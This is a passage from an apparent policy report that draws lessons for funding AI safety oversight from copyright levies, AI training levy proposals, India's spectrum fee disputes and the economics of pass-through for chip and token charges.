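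The rates also differ too much between countries to measure harm closely. The levy on a smartphone with 128 gigabytes of storage is €3.25 in Spain and €15.50 in Portugal, and it seems unlikely that Portuguese owners copy almost five times as much. The societies first asked for more than €35 per smartphone in Germany and €70 in Sweden, then settled for less. Companies have fought these tariffs in hundreds of court cases, some lasting more than 20 years, and have to set money aside in case they lose.

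Collection is expensive too. A company that sells several kinds of device in Greece may receive 72 invoices a quarter from 18 collecting societies. DigitalEurope cites a study by the Austrian Chamber of Commerce that found handling a €2.50 smartphone levy costs companies €11 on average. Both organisations represent businesses that pay the levies, so the €11 is probably a high estimate, but the paperwork plausibly costs a large share of such a small sum.

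The music industry rejects most of this criticism. CMU's *Tech sector wants EU to reform private copy levies* (2024) reports the reply from GESAC, which represents songwriters' collecting societies. GESAC said that levies generally have no impact on consumers and that the same devices usually cost more in Britain, which has no levy. It called DigitalEurope's paper inaccurate and outdated, and said the EU courts had already settled the legal questions. In its view, the real problem is that giant manufacturers won't comply with the law. It added that the levies pay hundreds of thousands of creators, perhaps millions, and support festivals and new artists.

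IMPALA, which represents independent record labels, defended the levy by saying that EU law requires the people who make private copies to pay for them, whereas government funding would spread the cost over all taxpayers. This is hard to reconcile with GESAC's argument, because if manufacturers absorb the levy and consumers pay nothing extra, the people who copy aren't paying for it. The British prices don't show who pays the levy, because €14 is small enough to be hidden by other differences in phone prices between countries.

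### The levy that missed the MP3 player

The United States had the opposite problem. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress put a levy of 2 percent on digital audio recorders and 3 percent on blank digital media. The law was aimed at products such as digital tape decks and left out computers.

In 1998 Diamond Multimedia launched the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music copied from a computer. The Recording Industry Association of America sued to stop its sale because Diamond had paid no levy and had not fitted the copying controls that the act required. A federal appeals court ruled in Diamond's favour in 1999. The act covered devices that recorded from "digital musical recordings", and the court held that a computer's hard drive was not one, because it also stored programs and other data. Later players that copied from computers were exempt from the levy for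 the same reason, at a time when people were giving up the machines the levy did cover.

Anyone drafting a chip levy would face the same trade-off. A narrow list of AI chips might miss the next design that can run the same models, as the American definition missed the Rio. A broad list would charge for chips in products that have little to do with advanced AI, just as Austria charges its copying levy on toys.

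### State funding in Finland

Finland dropped its device levy in 2015 and began compensating rightholders from the state budget. An independent research organisation measures private copying each year, an advisory board manages the fund, and the government publishes the results. DigitalEurope recommends this model because it costs less to run and gives rightholders stable payments.

The payments were stable only until the government needed to save money. In 2024 it announced a cut from €11 million to €5.5 million, and organisations from across the copyright industries protested, CMU reports. The cut is partly defensible because private copying has long been falling, and compensation should fall with the harm. The cost of inspecting AI developers is unlikely to fall in the same way, so a safety office whose funding was halved would have to do the same work with half the money.

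Spain had also tried state funding, but the EU court ruled against it in 2016 because Spain could not ensure that the people who made private copies bore the cost. Spain brought its levy back the next year. DigitalEurope suggests replacing levies with a contribution from each household. Raising €1 billion a year would take 42 cents a month from every household in the EU. This would be much simpler to administer, but households that copy nothing would still pay.

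### A levy for AI training

Developers train AI models on huge numbers of books, articles, songs and pictures. Nobody can easily tell how much each one contributed, which has revived the case for a levy. EU law lets developers copy works for training if they have lawful access and the rightholder has not opted out, but there is still no agreed technical standard for opting out.

*Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining* (Flisak, 2025) compares three ways of paying creators. Rightholders could use their right to opt out of text and data mining to negotiate paid licences, ideally collective ones. The law could allow all AI training in return for a fee, as it does for private copying. Or companies could pay a share of the revenue from AI systems whose output competes with human work, and collecting societies could use the money to support creators. Flisak prefers the opt-out because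 it already exists in law, but concedes that rightholders have trouble making it work.

Peukert (2025), an economist at the University of Lausanne, comes to a different conclusion in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament. He argues that AI needs a continuing supply of new human work, and cites evidence that creators produce less after learning that developers have trained on their work. His model compares four policies: free use, free use with an opt-out, a licensing market, and a compulsory licence at a rate set by an independent authority. The compulsory licence does best under most assumptions. Free use with an opt-out does worst because it shrinks the supply of training data without paying for new work. He also finds that users of AI, rather than AI companies, would bear most of the cost of royalties. The compulsory licence's advantage depends on keeping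 administration cheap, and the private copying levies are not an encouraging precedent.

The Parliament did not follow this advice. In July 2025 Axel Voss, the member in charge of its report, had proposed an interim fee of 5 to 7 percent of generative AI companies' global revenue. Open Future, a European think tank, objected in *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) that the draft didn't say which companies would owe the fee or which of their activities would count. Parliament had dropped the fee by March 2026. Its final resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), opposes giving AI companies a global training licence for a flat-rate payment. It calls for voluntary collective licences in each sector, with negotiated prices, and says rightholders must be able to refuse. Members passed it by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Agence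 Europe's *MEPs want to protect and remunerate copyrighted works used by generative AI* (2026).

Later that month Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, proposed a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider that markets or runs AI models in Europe. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the money would go to a central fund for new content and the cultural sector. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits over training on publicly available online material. The fund would not pay individual creators, though most of them consider such payment essential. Mistral has an interest in the proposal, since the legal protection would be worth a lot to it.

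Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (November 2026) develops the idea further by proposing that companies pay a percentage of their EU revenue from selling access to models. Researchers would be exempt, and so would developers who release open-source models, until somebody sells access to one. Most of the money would go to creators and rightholders, and a fixed share to libraries, archives, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Rightholders could no longer opt out of training on work they make public, but could keep work out of training by putting it behind a paywall.

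The most far-reaching proposal came in December 2025, when an Indian government committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence for training on all lawfully accessed works, with no opt-out. IP Helpdesk (2025), an EU advisory service on intellectual property, reports that developers would pay a fixed percentage of their global gross revenue once they commercialised a model. A single national body would collect the money and distribute it to rightholders who had registered their works.

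| Proposal | What the charge is based on | Who gets the money | Can rightholders refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's committee | Global revenue | Registered rightholders | No |
| Mensch | Revenue of providers active in Europe | A fund for culture | Not for work openly available online |
| Open Future | EU revenue from model access | Rightholders, libraries and similar bodies | Only by restricting access to the work |
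| European Parliament | Negotiated prices | Rightholders who agree to a licence | Yes |

Critics of the Indian plan argue that the market should set the price. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade group, objects that a percentage of global revenue is unrelated to how much Indian work a developer used, and that payments based on the number of registered works would reward quantity over quality. Charges on global revenue would also add up across countries. If 20 countries copied India and each took 1 percent, a developer would owe 20 percent of its global revenue. Charging only the revenue earned in each country would avoid this, and the same applies to a safety charge.

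*Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, doubts that one official body can find the right price and warns that the money may never reach creators. It cites an Indian labour welfare fund that holds 52 billion rupees it has not paid out. Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, thinks that large music labels and publishers would get most of the benefit. He considers the plan a tax on AI developers and suggests calling it one and sharing the money more widely.

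Direct licensing avoids these problems for rightholders big enough to negotiate. A newspaper group can sell its archive at a price that reflects what the archive is worth to the developer, or refuse to sell. But a developer can't negotiate with every blogger and photographer on the internet, which is why blanket licences exist, and the largest developers tend to sign deals with the largest rightholders. A levy reaches everyone else, but pays each of them little. If one raised €200 million a year for 10 million creators, each would get €20 before administrative costs.

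None of these proposals is law. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promised to review the copyright directive and explore ways to make licensing easier, but did not mention a levy. It then ran a consultation on copyright that closed on 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). On the same day, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion in the first generative AI copyright case to reach the court, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its chatbot. He considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, though he analysed them anyway (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). If the judges agree, the case may not settle whether developers owe anything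 for training.

India's plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). In July the Delhi High Court refused an interim injunction against OpenAI and provisionally found that OpenAI's training on a news agency's articles did not infringe copyright. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the judge thought developing a language model would not be viable if it needed licences from many sources. A blanket licence would remove that difficulty, but making developers pay for one is harder to justify if training doesn't infringe copyright.

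### Paying for safety instead of songs

Much of the expense and argument in media levies comes from dividing the money. The proceeds belong to particular people, so somebody has to survey what people copy, split the total between music and film, and track down the songwriters. A safety charge would mostly buy public goods, such as model testing and published research. A government can fund those with a single transfer to a testing centre or research fund, without working out how much each citizen benefited. Compensating victims would still require a fund to identify the people harmed and decide what each is owed.

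Some copyright proposals avoid the division problem in this way. *Key Issues* (2026), from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind widely used open licences, calls for a levy to support open information in general, with no right to individual payment. This is the copyright proposal closest to a safety fund, and it would face the same question of who chooses the projects.

A safety charge could also avoid most lawsuits over rates if, like New York's levy, it only covered an office's costs. Companies could then dispute only the budget and how to divide it among themselves. The EU court, by contrast, ties the private copying levy to harm, so companies can keep disputing how much harm a phone does.

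A levy on every AI chip would still charge harmless users, such as a hospital that reads scans or a weather service that runs forecasts, just as the copying levies charge an office for discs that hold its accounts. A levy that only paid for oversight would be much smaller relative to the price, however. The $20 chip levy in the earlier example would add less than 0.1 percent, while a levy of €14 is 2.8 percent of the price of a €500 phone. At that rate, refunds would hardly be worth claiming, since a hospital with 50 chips would get back $1,000, minus the cost of filing the claim. If the levy were $1,000 per chip, the same hospital would lose $50,000. It would need an exemption that applied automatically when it bought the chips, because the European record suggests that most buyers entitled to a refund never receive one.

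## Spectrum fees: fixed payments or a share of revenue

Mobile phone companies pay governments for the right to use radio frequencies, or spectrum. Some governments charge a fixed sum and others take a share of revenue. India moved its operators from fixed fees to a revenue share in 1999, so its experience shows what can go wrong with each.

### What operators pay for

Two networks that transmit on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so a government usually gives each band to one operator in an area. Rivals without a band can't enter the market. A licensed operator can therefore earn more than it needs to stay in business. Economists call this excess "rent", and a spectrum fee takes some of it for the public.

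In an auction, operators bid a lump sum for a licence that may last 20 years. Britain raised £22.5 billion in 2000 by selling five licences for 3G, the first mobile networks designed for internet use.

Britain charges annual fees for some bands, usually after a licence's first 20 years. Ofcom's *Review of annual licence fees* explains that the regulator sets them at its estimate of the spectrum's market value, roughly what the next-best user would pay. If a band is worth less than this to an operator, the operator has a reason to return or sell it.

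In July 2025 Ofcom set the fee for the 900 MHz band at £1.032 million a year per megahertz. According to ISPreview, the annual fee is 6.33 percent of the spectrum's estimated lump-sum value, which implies a value of about £16.3 million per megahertz. An operator with 10 MHz pays £10.3 million a year however much traffic it carries. If the band adds only £8 million a year to the operator's profit before the fee, the operator would do better to sell the spectrum.

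The estimates can become outdated. Virgin Media O2 complained in its response to the review that fees had risen with inflation while market values had fallen. The review cut the industry's total fees from about £325 million a year to £265 million.

Zagdanski, Castells and Bahia (2025), in *Global Spectrum Pricing*, argue that a right to trade spectrum gives the same incentive without a fee. They work for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. They have a point about efficiency, because an operator that keeps a band it could sell gives up the sale price, as a company does when it uses a free carbon permit. Without a fee, though, the rent goes to the operator rather than the public.

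Under a revenue share, the government takes a percentage of what the operator earns. It can do this without estimating what the spectrum is worth, but it has to define revenue.

### India's switch to a revenue share

India sold its first mobile licences in the mid-1990s for fixed annual fees. Bidders badly overestimated how many people would pay for mobile calls, and by 1999 many operators had fallen behind with their payments. A new telecoms policy let them switch to a revenue share from 1 August 1999. In return they had to pay their arrears, drop their lawsuits and accept more competitors.

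The share started at a provisional 15 percent and later fell to 8 percent. Operators also paid a separate percentage of revenue for using spectrum. The fixed fees were supposed to give the government a guaranteed income, but that depended on operators being able to pay.

The licences applied the percentage to "adjusted gross revenue". This included interest, rent and the proceeds of asset sales, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Freezes Vodafone-Idea's Dues, Grants A 5-Year Moratorium on Payments*. Operators could deduct sales taxes and money they passed on to other networks, but they argued that only income from telecoms services should count.

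Suppose an operator collected 1,000 million rupees from customers, passed 150 million to other networks and earned 100 million from interest, rent and the sale of old buildings. At 8 percent, it owed 76 million rupees if revenue included that last 100 million, as the government held, and 68 million if it did not, as the operator held. The difference of 8 million is small, but the two sides fought over the definition in tribunals and courts from 2003 to 2019. At 14 percent compound interest, 8 million rupees left unpaid in 2007 would have grown to almost 39 million by 2019.

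India's Supreme Court sided with the government on 24 October 2019. The government claimed about 926 billion rupees in licence fees, then about $13 billion. A quarter of that was unpaid fees, and the rest was interest, penalties and interest on the penalties. Unpaid spectrum charges brought the total to about 1.47 trillion rupees. Vodafone Idea, one of the three large private operators, reported a quarterly loss of 509 billion rupees, then the largest in Indian corporate history.

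The Department of Telecommunications also applied the ruling to state-owned companies that held telecoms licences as a sideline, including GAIL, a gas distributor. It billed them for about 4 trillion rupees because the definition seemed to cover all their income, including sales of gas. The court objected in June 2020, and the department withdrew 96 percent of the demand.

### The relief that followed

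In September 2020 the court gave operators ten years to pay. A year later the government removed non-telecoms income from the definition, but only for future fees. It also offered to postpone payments for up to four years and ended the percentage charge on spectrum bought in later auctions.

Operators could pay the interest on postponed dues in shares. The state now owns about 49 percent of Vodafone Idea after converting more than 520 billion rupees of dues into shares, according to The Pioneer's *Vodafone Idea gets Rs 26.8 crore DoT notice for default* (2026). It is therefore the company's largest shareholder as well as its regulator and creditor. In July 2026 the Department of Telecommunications sent the company a notice for 268 million rupees for allegedly building its network too slowly.

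Vodafone Idea got further relief after the Supreme Court allowed the government in late 2025 to reassess what the company owed. The government froze the dues at 877 billion rupees in December and cut them to 640 billion (about $7 billion) on 30 April 2026. The company pays at most 1.24 billion rupees a year until 2031, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Vodafone Idea Gets Relief On AGR-Linked Dues; Payments Staggered Till 2041* (2026). The credit rating agency ICRA reports payments of about 1 billion a year from 2032 to 2035 and six equal instalments from 2036 to 2041.

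Each instalment would be about 107 billion rupees. If the frozen sum carries no further interest, the six instalments are worth about 250 billion rupees today at a discount rate of 8 percent, less than a third of the sum frozen in December.

Relief for one company also gives the others a reason to ask for it. Outlook Business' *After 27% AGR Cut, Here's What Vodafone Idea Still Needs to Pay* reports that Bharti Airtel, a stronger competitor, may seek a similar cut. The industry still owed 1.41 trillion rupees at the end of March 2026, including 412 billion owed by Bharti's group, according to IANS's *AGR dues of telcos stand at Rs 1.41 lakh crore* (2026).

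Fixed charges have caused long disputes in India too. In 2012 the Supreme Court cancelled 122 licences the government had sold four years earlier at 2001 prices, without an auction. The government then demanded a one-time charge from operators that held more spectrum than a set limit. Operators sued in January 2013, saying they had already paid. Business Today's *Big win for Airtel, Voda* (2026) reports that the Bombay High Court struck the charge down in June 2026, saving the operators more than 240 billion rupees. The operators could calculate what they owed, but they disputed the government's right to add a charge afterwards.

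### Do large upfront fees harm customers?

Many economists used to think that an upfront fee had no effect on prices, because once an operator has paid, the money is gone whatever it charges its customers. Sims, in *Do spectrum costs have any effect on consumer prices*, compares the operator to a landlord who overpays for a house but still can't charge twice the going rent.

The main counterargument is that debt from paying the fees can make it harder for operators to invest. Many of Europe's largest operators borrowed heavily for the 3G auctions. Their share prices fell and they found it harder to raise money for investment, according to *Do high spectrum prices damage investment incentives and increase consumer prices?* Operators also have to bid again for later licences, so in the long run they need to earn enough to cover the fees.

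The mobile industry paid for much of the research that finds harm from high spectrum costs. GSMA's *Effective Spectrum Pricing* (2018), which the consultancy NERA prepared, linked high spending on spectrum to worse networks and higher prices for mobile data. It put the loss to consumers at $250 billion across countries where spectrum cost more than the global median.

Castells and Bahia (2019), in *The impact of spectrum prices on consumers*, also for the GSMA, followed 229 operators in 64 countries from 2010 to 2017. They allowed for differences in income, population density, competition and the amount of spectrum each operator held. Operators may bid more where they already expect high prices or wide coverage, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In one test, the researchers therefore used only the part of the spectrum price they could predict from outside influences, such as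 the government's short-term debt in developing countries and spectrum prices nearby in developed ones.

In that test, a 10 percent higher spectrum price was associated with about 5 percentage points less 4G coverage in developing countries and 1.6 points less in developed ones. But a country whose government is short of money may also have a weak economy, which discourages investment even when spectrum is cheap. Adjusting for income per person removes only part of that problem. Castells and Bahia also found some evidence of higher consumer prices in developing countries, which they didn't consider definitive, and inconclusive results elsewhere.

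Zagdanski and colleagues extended this work to more than 230 operators in 97 countries from 2014 to 2023. Spectrum cost operators 7.4 percent of revenue on average in 2023, up from 4.5 percent in 2014. When the cost was 10 percentage points of revenue higher, 4G coverage was 4 points lower and 5G coverage 6 points lower. In a conference paper, *The Dynamics of Spectrum Cost in the Era of 4G and 5G* (2025), the same three economists put the loss of coverage at no more than 2 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

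Academic studies have mostly found less harm. *Does spectrum auctioning harm consumers?* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2011) compared 21 rich countries and found no evidence that 3G auctions or fees affected prices, investment or competition, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect. *Spectrum fees and market performance* (Cambini and Garelli, 2017) studied 24 countries from 2005 to 2014 and found no significant link between fees and the industry's revenue. But revenue could stay the same if prices rose and people used their phones less.

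*The effects of spectrum allocation mechanisms on market outcomes* (Kuroda and Baquero Forero, 2017) is an exception among the academic studies. It compares 47 countries that allocated spectrum between 2000 and 2008, either by auction or by choosing the best business plan. According to Castells and Bahia, it found that 2 to 9 percent fewer people took up 3G after auctions. The study compares allocation methods, so it addresses the size of the fee only indirectly.

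Upfront fees probably have little effect on prices, but very high ones probably slow network construction, especially in poorer countries. Delays in releasing spectrum may matter more than its price. Castells and Bahia found that releasing 4G spectrum at least two years late reduced coverage by 11 to 16 percentage points. This evidence doesn't suggest that a small safety charge on AI developers would hold back investment. New York's developers will probably pay a tiny fraction of one percent of their revenue, compared with 7.4 percent for spectrum.

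### Who carries the risk

A fixed fee leaves the operator with the risk that business will go badly, while a fee set as a percentage of revenue falls when revenue falls. Pakistan and Egypt set fees in dollars, and their currencies then lost value. Spectrum costs rose from 10 to 23 percent of operators' revenue in Pakistan between 2014 and 2023, and from 11 to 22 percent in Egypt, according to Zagdanski and colleagues.

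A revenue share takes only part of this risk off the operator. Suppose one operator pays $100 million a year and another pays 10 percent of revenue, and both expect $1 billion in revenue. If revenue falls to $850 million for each, the first operator bears the full $150 million shortfall, while the second pays $15 million less in fees and bears the remaining $135 million.

The difference is bigger at the start. An operator that earns $200 million in its first year would owe $100 million under the fixed fee but only $20 million under the revenue share. Large companies cope better with the fixed fee because they can borrow more cheaply and spread the cost over more customers. A revenue share makes it easier for a small company to enter, but the government waits longer for its money and may get less than it planned.

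Like a token fee, a revenue share discourages some sales. For phone calls that is usually a waste, since one more call on a quiet network harms nobody.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Spectrum fees work partly because operators can pay them out of economic rent. One company's AI model doesn't stop another company from training an equally good one, and no government owns the ability to train such models. A fee on AI developers may therefore come out of money they need to stay in business.

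Suppose AI developers earn $12 billion a year between them before fixed costs, however many there are, and share it equally. Each must spend $2 billion a year to stay competitive, so six developers can survive, with nothing left over. If the government charges each one $1 billion a year, only four can survive. But if the government had licensed only four developers from the start, each would have $1 billion left over and could pay the fee and stay in the market. The argument that a sunk fee doesn't affect the market holds only when the fee doesn't change the number of developers.

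The rent argument applies to AI wherever the government makes a permission scarce. One example is the American export licences that Nvidia agreed to pay for with a share of its chip sales to China. A cap on the number of companies allowed to train the largest models would also create scarcity, and auctioning the permissions could recover for the public some of the extra profit that the cap created.

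An auction would give those licences to the companies that expected to earn the most from them. Those companies aren't necessarily the safest, so the government would have to test bidders' safety before letting them take part.

A safety office funded by licence auctions would also have a financial reason to keep licences scarce, because it could lose income by deciding that another developer was safe enough to enter. Zagdanski and colleagues found that operators paid 50 percent more for spectrum in markets where it was scarce than in markets with twice as much available. Hazlett and Munoz, who studied 28 mobile markets, warned that auction rules designed to raise revenue can conflict with the public's interest in cheap and widely available service.

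Ofcom charges annual fees because an operator that couldn't trade its spectrum could otherwise leave it idle at no cost. That reason doesn't apply to chips. A company that wants an AI chip already has to outbid other buyers, so the price reflects what the chip is worth to those buyers. A chip levy could raise money for safety, but it isn't needed to put chips to their best use.

AI companies would probably have more trouble than Indian operators in separating the revenue that counts. Interest and rent appear on their own lines in a company's accounts, but a search engine that shows advertisements next to AI answers earns money from both together, and a tax office would have to decide how much came from AI. Counting all of a company's revenue would avoid that question, but then an online retailer with one large model would pay on its shoe sales, much as GAIL's bill counted its gas sales.

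The length of the dispute also hurt India's operators. A law on AI revenue could require the tax office to settle each year's definition and accounts within a fixed time, and limit the interest on sums a company disputed in good faith. A company that lost its dispute would then owe little more than the original difference, which in the example was 8 million rupees on a bill of 76 million.

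## Who ends up paying, and what output is lost

The company billed for a charge doesn't always bear the burden. A cloud provider that owes a levy on its chips can raise its prices for developers, and a developer that owes a fee on tokens can raise its prices for businesses. Economists call the final division of the burden the incidence of the charge. Pass-through is the share of the charge that reaches buyers as a higher price.

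A charge also reduces output. When it raises the price, some buyers give up a purchase that was worth more to them than it cost to supply. They lose the benefit, the seller loses the sale, and the government collects nothing on the lost purchase.

### How buyers and sellers split a charge

In a market with many competing sellers, the pass-through is:

ρ = ε_S / (ε_S + ε_D)

ε_S is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price rises by 1 percent. ε_D is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers then cut the amount they want, written as a positive number. Whichever side can more easily do without the trade bears less of the charge.

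Suppose tokens sell for $10 per million, the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1. The pass-through is then three-quarters, meaning buyers bear three-quarters of any fee. If the government imposes a fee of 40 cents per million tokens, buyers pay $10.30 and sellers keep $9.90. Buyers face a price 3 percent higher and use 3 percent fewer tokens. The result is the same whether the law bills sellers or buyers. If it billed buyers, sellers would charge $9.90 and buyers would pay the 40 cents to the government.

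The split changes over time because data centres take years to build. In the first months after a new fee, the supply elasticity might be only 0.25, and buyers would pay a fifth of the fee, or 8 cents of the 40. As companies built fewer data centres in response, buyers would pay a larger share.

### When there are few sellers

In 2013 the economists Glen Weyl and Michal Fabinger extended the formula to markets where sellers have some power over the price. If each unit costs the same to make, it becomes:

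ρ = 1 / (1 + θ/m)

θ measures market power, from 0 under full competition to 1 for a monopoly, and m describes the shape of demand. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, m is 1. A monopolist then passes on half of a charge, and three equal rivals that compete over how much to sell pass on three-quarters. Other shapes give very different answers. If the demand elasticity is 3 at every price, m is −3, and a monopolist raises its price by $1.50 for each dollar of the charge.

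A small charge also reduces a monopolist's profit by about as much as the government collects, and any loss to buyers is additional. In the earlier example, a chip cost $8,000 to make and sold for $30,000. Suppose $30,000 is the most profitable price for a single seller facing straight-line demand. The table compares two levies, per 1,000 chips sold before either was imposed.

| | No levy | $3,000 per chip | 10 percent of the price |
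|---|---|---|---|
| Price to buyers | $30,000 | $31,500 | $30,444 |
| Chips sold | 1,000 | 932 | 980 |
| Money raised | $0 | $2.8 million | $3.0 million |
| Maker's lost profit | $0 | $2.9 million | $3.0 million |
| Buyers' loss | $0 | $1.4 million | $0.4 million |

The percentage levy raises slightly more money and does much less damage. The fixed levy raises the cost of selling one more chip from $8,000 to $11,000. The percentage levy takes a tenth of any price increase, so the maker gains less by raising the price, and the levy affects the price only as much as a rise in cost to $8,889 would. A tax on profit alone would leave the price at $30,000, because the most profitable price would not change.

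### From the chip maker to the consumer

Chip makers currently have the most room to absorb a charge. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of 67%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, note that if producers of computing hardware earn monopoly profits, taxing those profits is an efficient way to raise money. A levy per chip is a less efficient way to tax them, as the table shows.

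A chip maker with large margins might still pass a levy on to its customers. Rising costs have already led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its next financial year (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). At first, though, a levy would probably come mostly out of Nvidia's profit, because the company has already committed to buying so many supplies that it has little to gain from raising prices and selling fewer chips. Those commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

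The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre sales that quarter, so they can bargain over who pays. Their power over their own customers depends on which models they host. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies hosting models, mostly open-weight ones, on the marketplace OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during 2025. With that much competition, hosts would probably pass on to customers nearly all of a fee that applied to every host.

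A fee on only some hosts would be harder to pass on to customers. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sold the same open-weight model on the same day and found an elasticity of about 1.1, so a host that raised its price by 10 percent while its rivals didn't would lose roughly 10 percent of its traffic. That loss is surprisingly small for an identical model, and part of it reflects OpenRouter's software choosing the host. For closed models, hosts' contracts lead them to charge almost exactly the developer's own price, and would largely determine whether the host or the developer paid the fee.

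Developers' response to a fee is harder to predict. In a student paper, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) reports that five developers supplied 87 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter between August 2025 and February 2026. Lisk estimates a demand elasticity of about 0.78 for one developer's models in a given price tier, but the estimate rises to 1.10 under a different assumption about market size. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with profit maximisation, because at that elasticity a company could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and take in more money. Either the estimate is too low or developers keep prices down to win customers. In the second case, a developer might absorb a fee for years if its investors were willing to cover it.

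Developers of closed models also rarely change a model's price once they have set it. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9 percent of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5 percent for open ones. Developers of closed models might therefore add a new fee as a separate line on the invoice or include it in the price of their next model.

Business customers can't easily avoid a higher price in the short run. More than half of the companies on Microsoft's cloud used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their work to a single model. Lisk also found that customers seldom switched between open and closed models when prices changed. Whether a business passes the cost on to its own customers depends on its competitors. For the law firm whose contract check cost 49 cents, a 3 percent fee would add 1.5 cents to a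 service that might cost the client $200. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that companies with critical tasks will pay high prices, while hobbyists move to cheaper models.

Someone with a $20 monthly subscription pays nothing extra for another question, so a token fee wouldn't discourage them from asking it. The provider could raise the subscription price or lower the limits on use. It can't bill people who use a free chatbot, so advertisers, paying customers or investors would have to cover the fees on their use.

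A small charge adds little to anyone's costs. Suppose a chip runs for four years and a cloud provider rents it out for $3 an hour. A levy of $20 per chip would add 0.06 cents to the cost of each hour, or 0.02 percent of the rent.

### Small developers and thresholds

A flat levy on each developer doesn't change the cost of producing one more answer, so developers have no reason to raise prices. Their owners pay instead, and the levy matters far more to the owners of a small company. A $5 million levy is 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales and 10 percent for one with $50 million. The small developer can't recover the money by charging more than its larger rivals. If it closes, those rivals face less competition, and customers may end up paying higher prices.

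The paperwork may be less of a problem. Faivre and Cen argue that companies already know how to file taxes, so even small ones can often handle a new tax without hiring a compliance team.

An exemption below a threshold protects small companies, but the charge jumps from zero to the full amount once a company crosses it. Suppose every developer with sales above $500 million owes $1.5 million and earns 20 cents of profit per dollar of sales. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in sales earns $400,000 more profit but owes $1.5 million. It isn't better off until its sales pass about $507 million. If the charge were $50 million, its sales would have to reach about $750 million, and it might prefer to stop growing or to delay a contract until the next year.

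Companies respond to size thresholds. In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of companies just below that size.

A government can remove the sudden jump in the charge at the threshold by charging only for revenue above it. At 0.5 percent of revenue above $500 million, a company with sales of $510 million would owe $50,000. The charge would then no longer be flat, and it would slightly discourage each extra sale above the threshold.

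### Free permits and windfall profits

Carbon markets offer some of the best measurements of pass-through. Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant studied Spain's wholesale electricity market around the start of the EU's emissions trading system. When the cost of emissions rose by one euro, the price of electricity rose by about 80 cents on average, and by about a euro at the busiest hours. Buyers of electricity barely respond to its price, and power companies can adjust quickly because they submit new offers for every hour of the day.

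Most of those companies had received their permits free. They raised their prices anyway, since they could have sold each permit they used. Suppose a permit for one tonne of carbon dioxide costs €20 and a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so its emissions cost €8 per megawatt-hour. If the plant passes on 80 percent of that cost, the price of electricity rises by €6.40. A coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes receives the same higher price, and so does a nuclear plant that needs no permits.

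| Gain or loss per megawatt-hour | Free permits | Permits bought at €20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | +€6.40 | −€1.60 |
| Coal plant | +€6.40 | −€11.60 |
| Nuclear plant | +€6.40 | +€6.40 |

Customers pay the same whether the government gives emissions permits away or sells them. Power companies keep the money when permits are free, while the government collects most of it from the plants that pollute when permits are sold. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch power companies were passing on 60 to 100 percent of emissions costs and making large windfall profits. From 2013 the EU made most power companies buy their permits but kept giving free ones to much of industry.

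Free allowances for AI companies could have the same effect. Company A, in the earlier example of three companies sharing a safety budget, sells 9,000 trillion tokens a year. If A needed a permit for each token, permits cost 10 cents per million tokens, and A passed 80 percent of that cost on to customers, they would pay about $720 million more a year. A would keep all of that money if the government gave the permits away. If the government sold them, it would collect about $900 million, six times the $150 million safety budget in that example. The windfall might arrive more slowly than in electricity because developers of closed models rarely change their prices.

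If a government hands out free permits according to past use, a new developer has to buy what its established rivals received for nothing. Under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, by contrast, a company receives, for each extra operation, most of the permits that operation requires, so prices hardly rise and the windfall is small.

### The case against taxing compute

Many economists and think tanks oppose a tax on computing power, mostly in response to proposals to tax AI to help displaced workers. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, argues that higher costs would slow AI adoption, particularly by smaller companies. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution.

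This objection draws on a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They considered a government that needs money and can tax everything households buy and sell at whatever rates it likes. They showed that if companies keep no untaxed pure profit, the best tax system doesn't disturb how companies produce things. The government should therefore tax final sales to households and leave purchases between companies untaxed.

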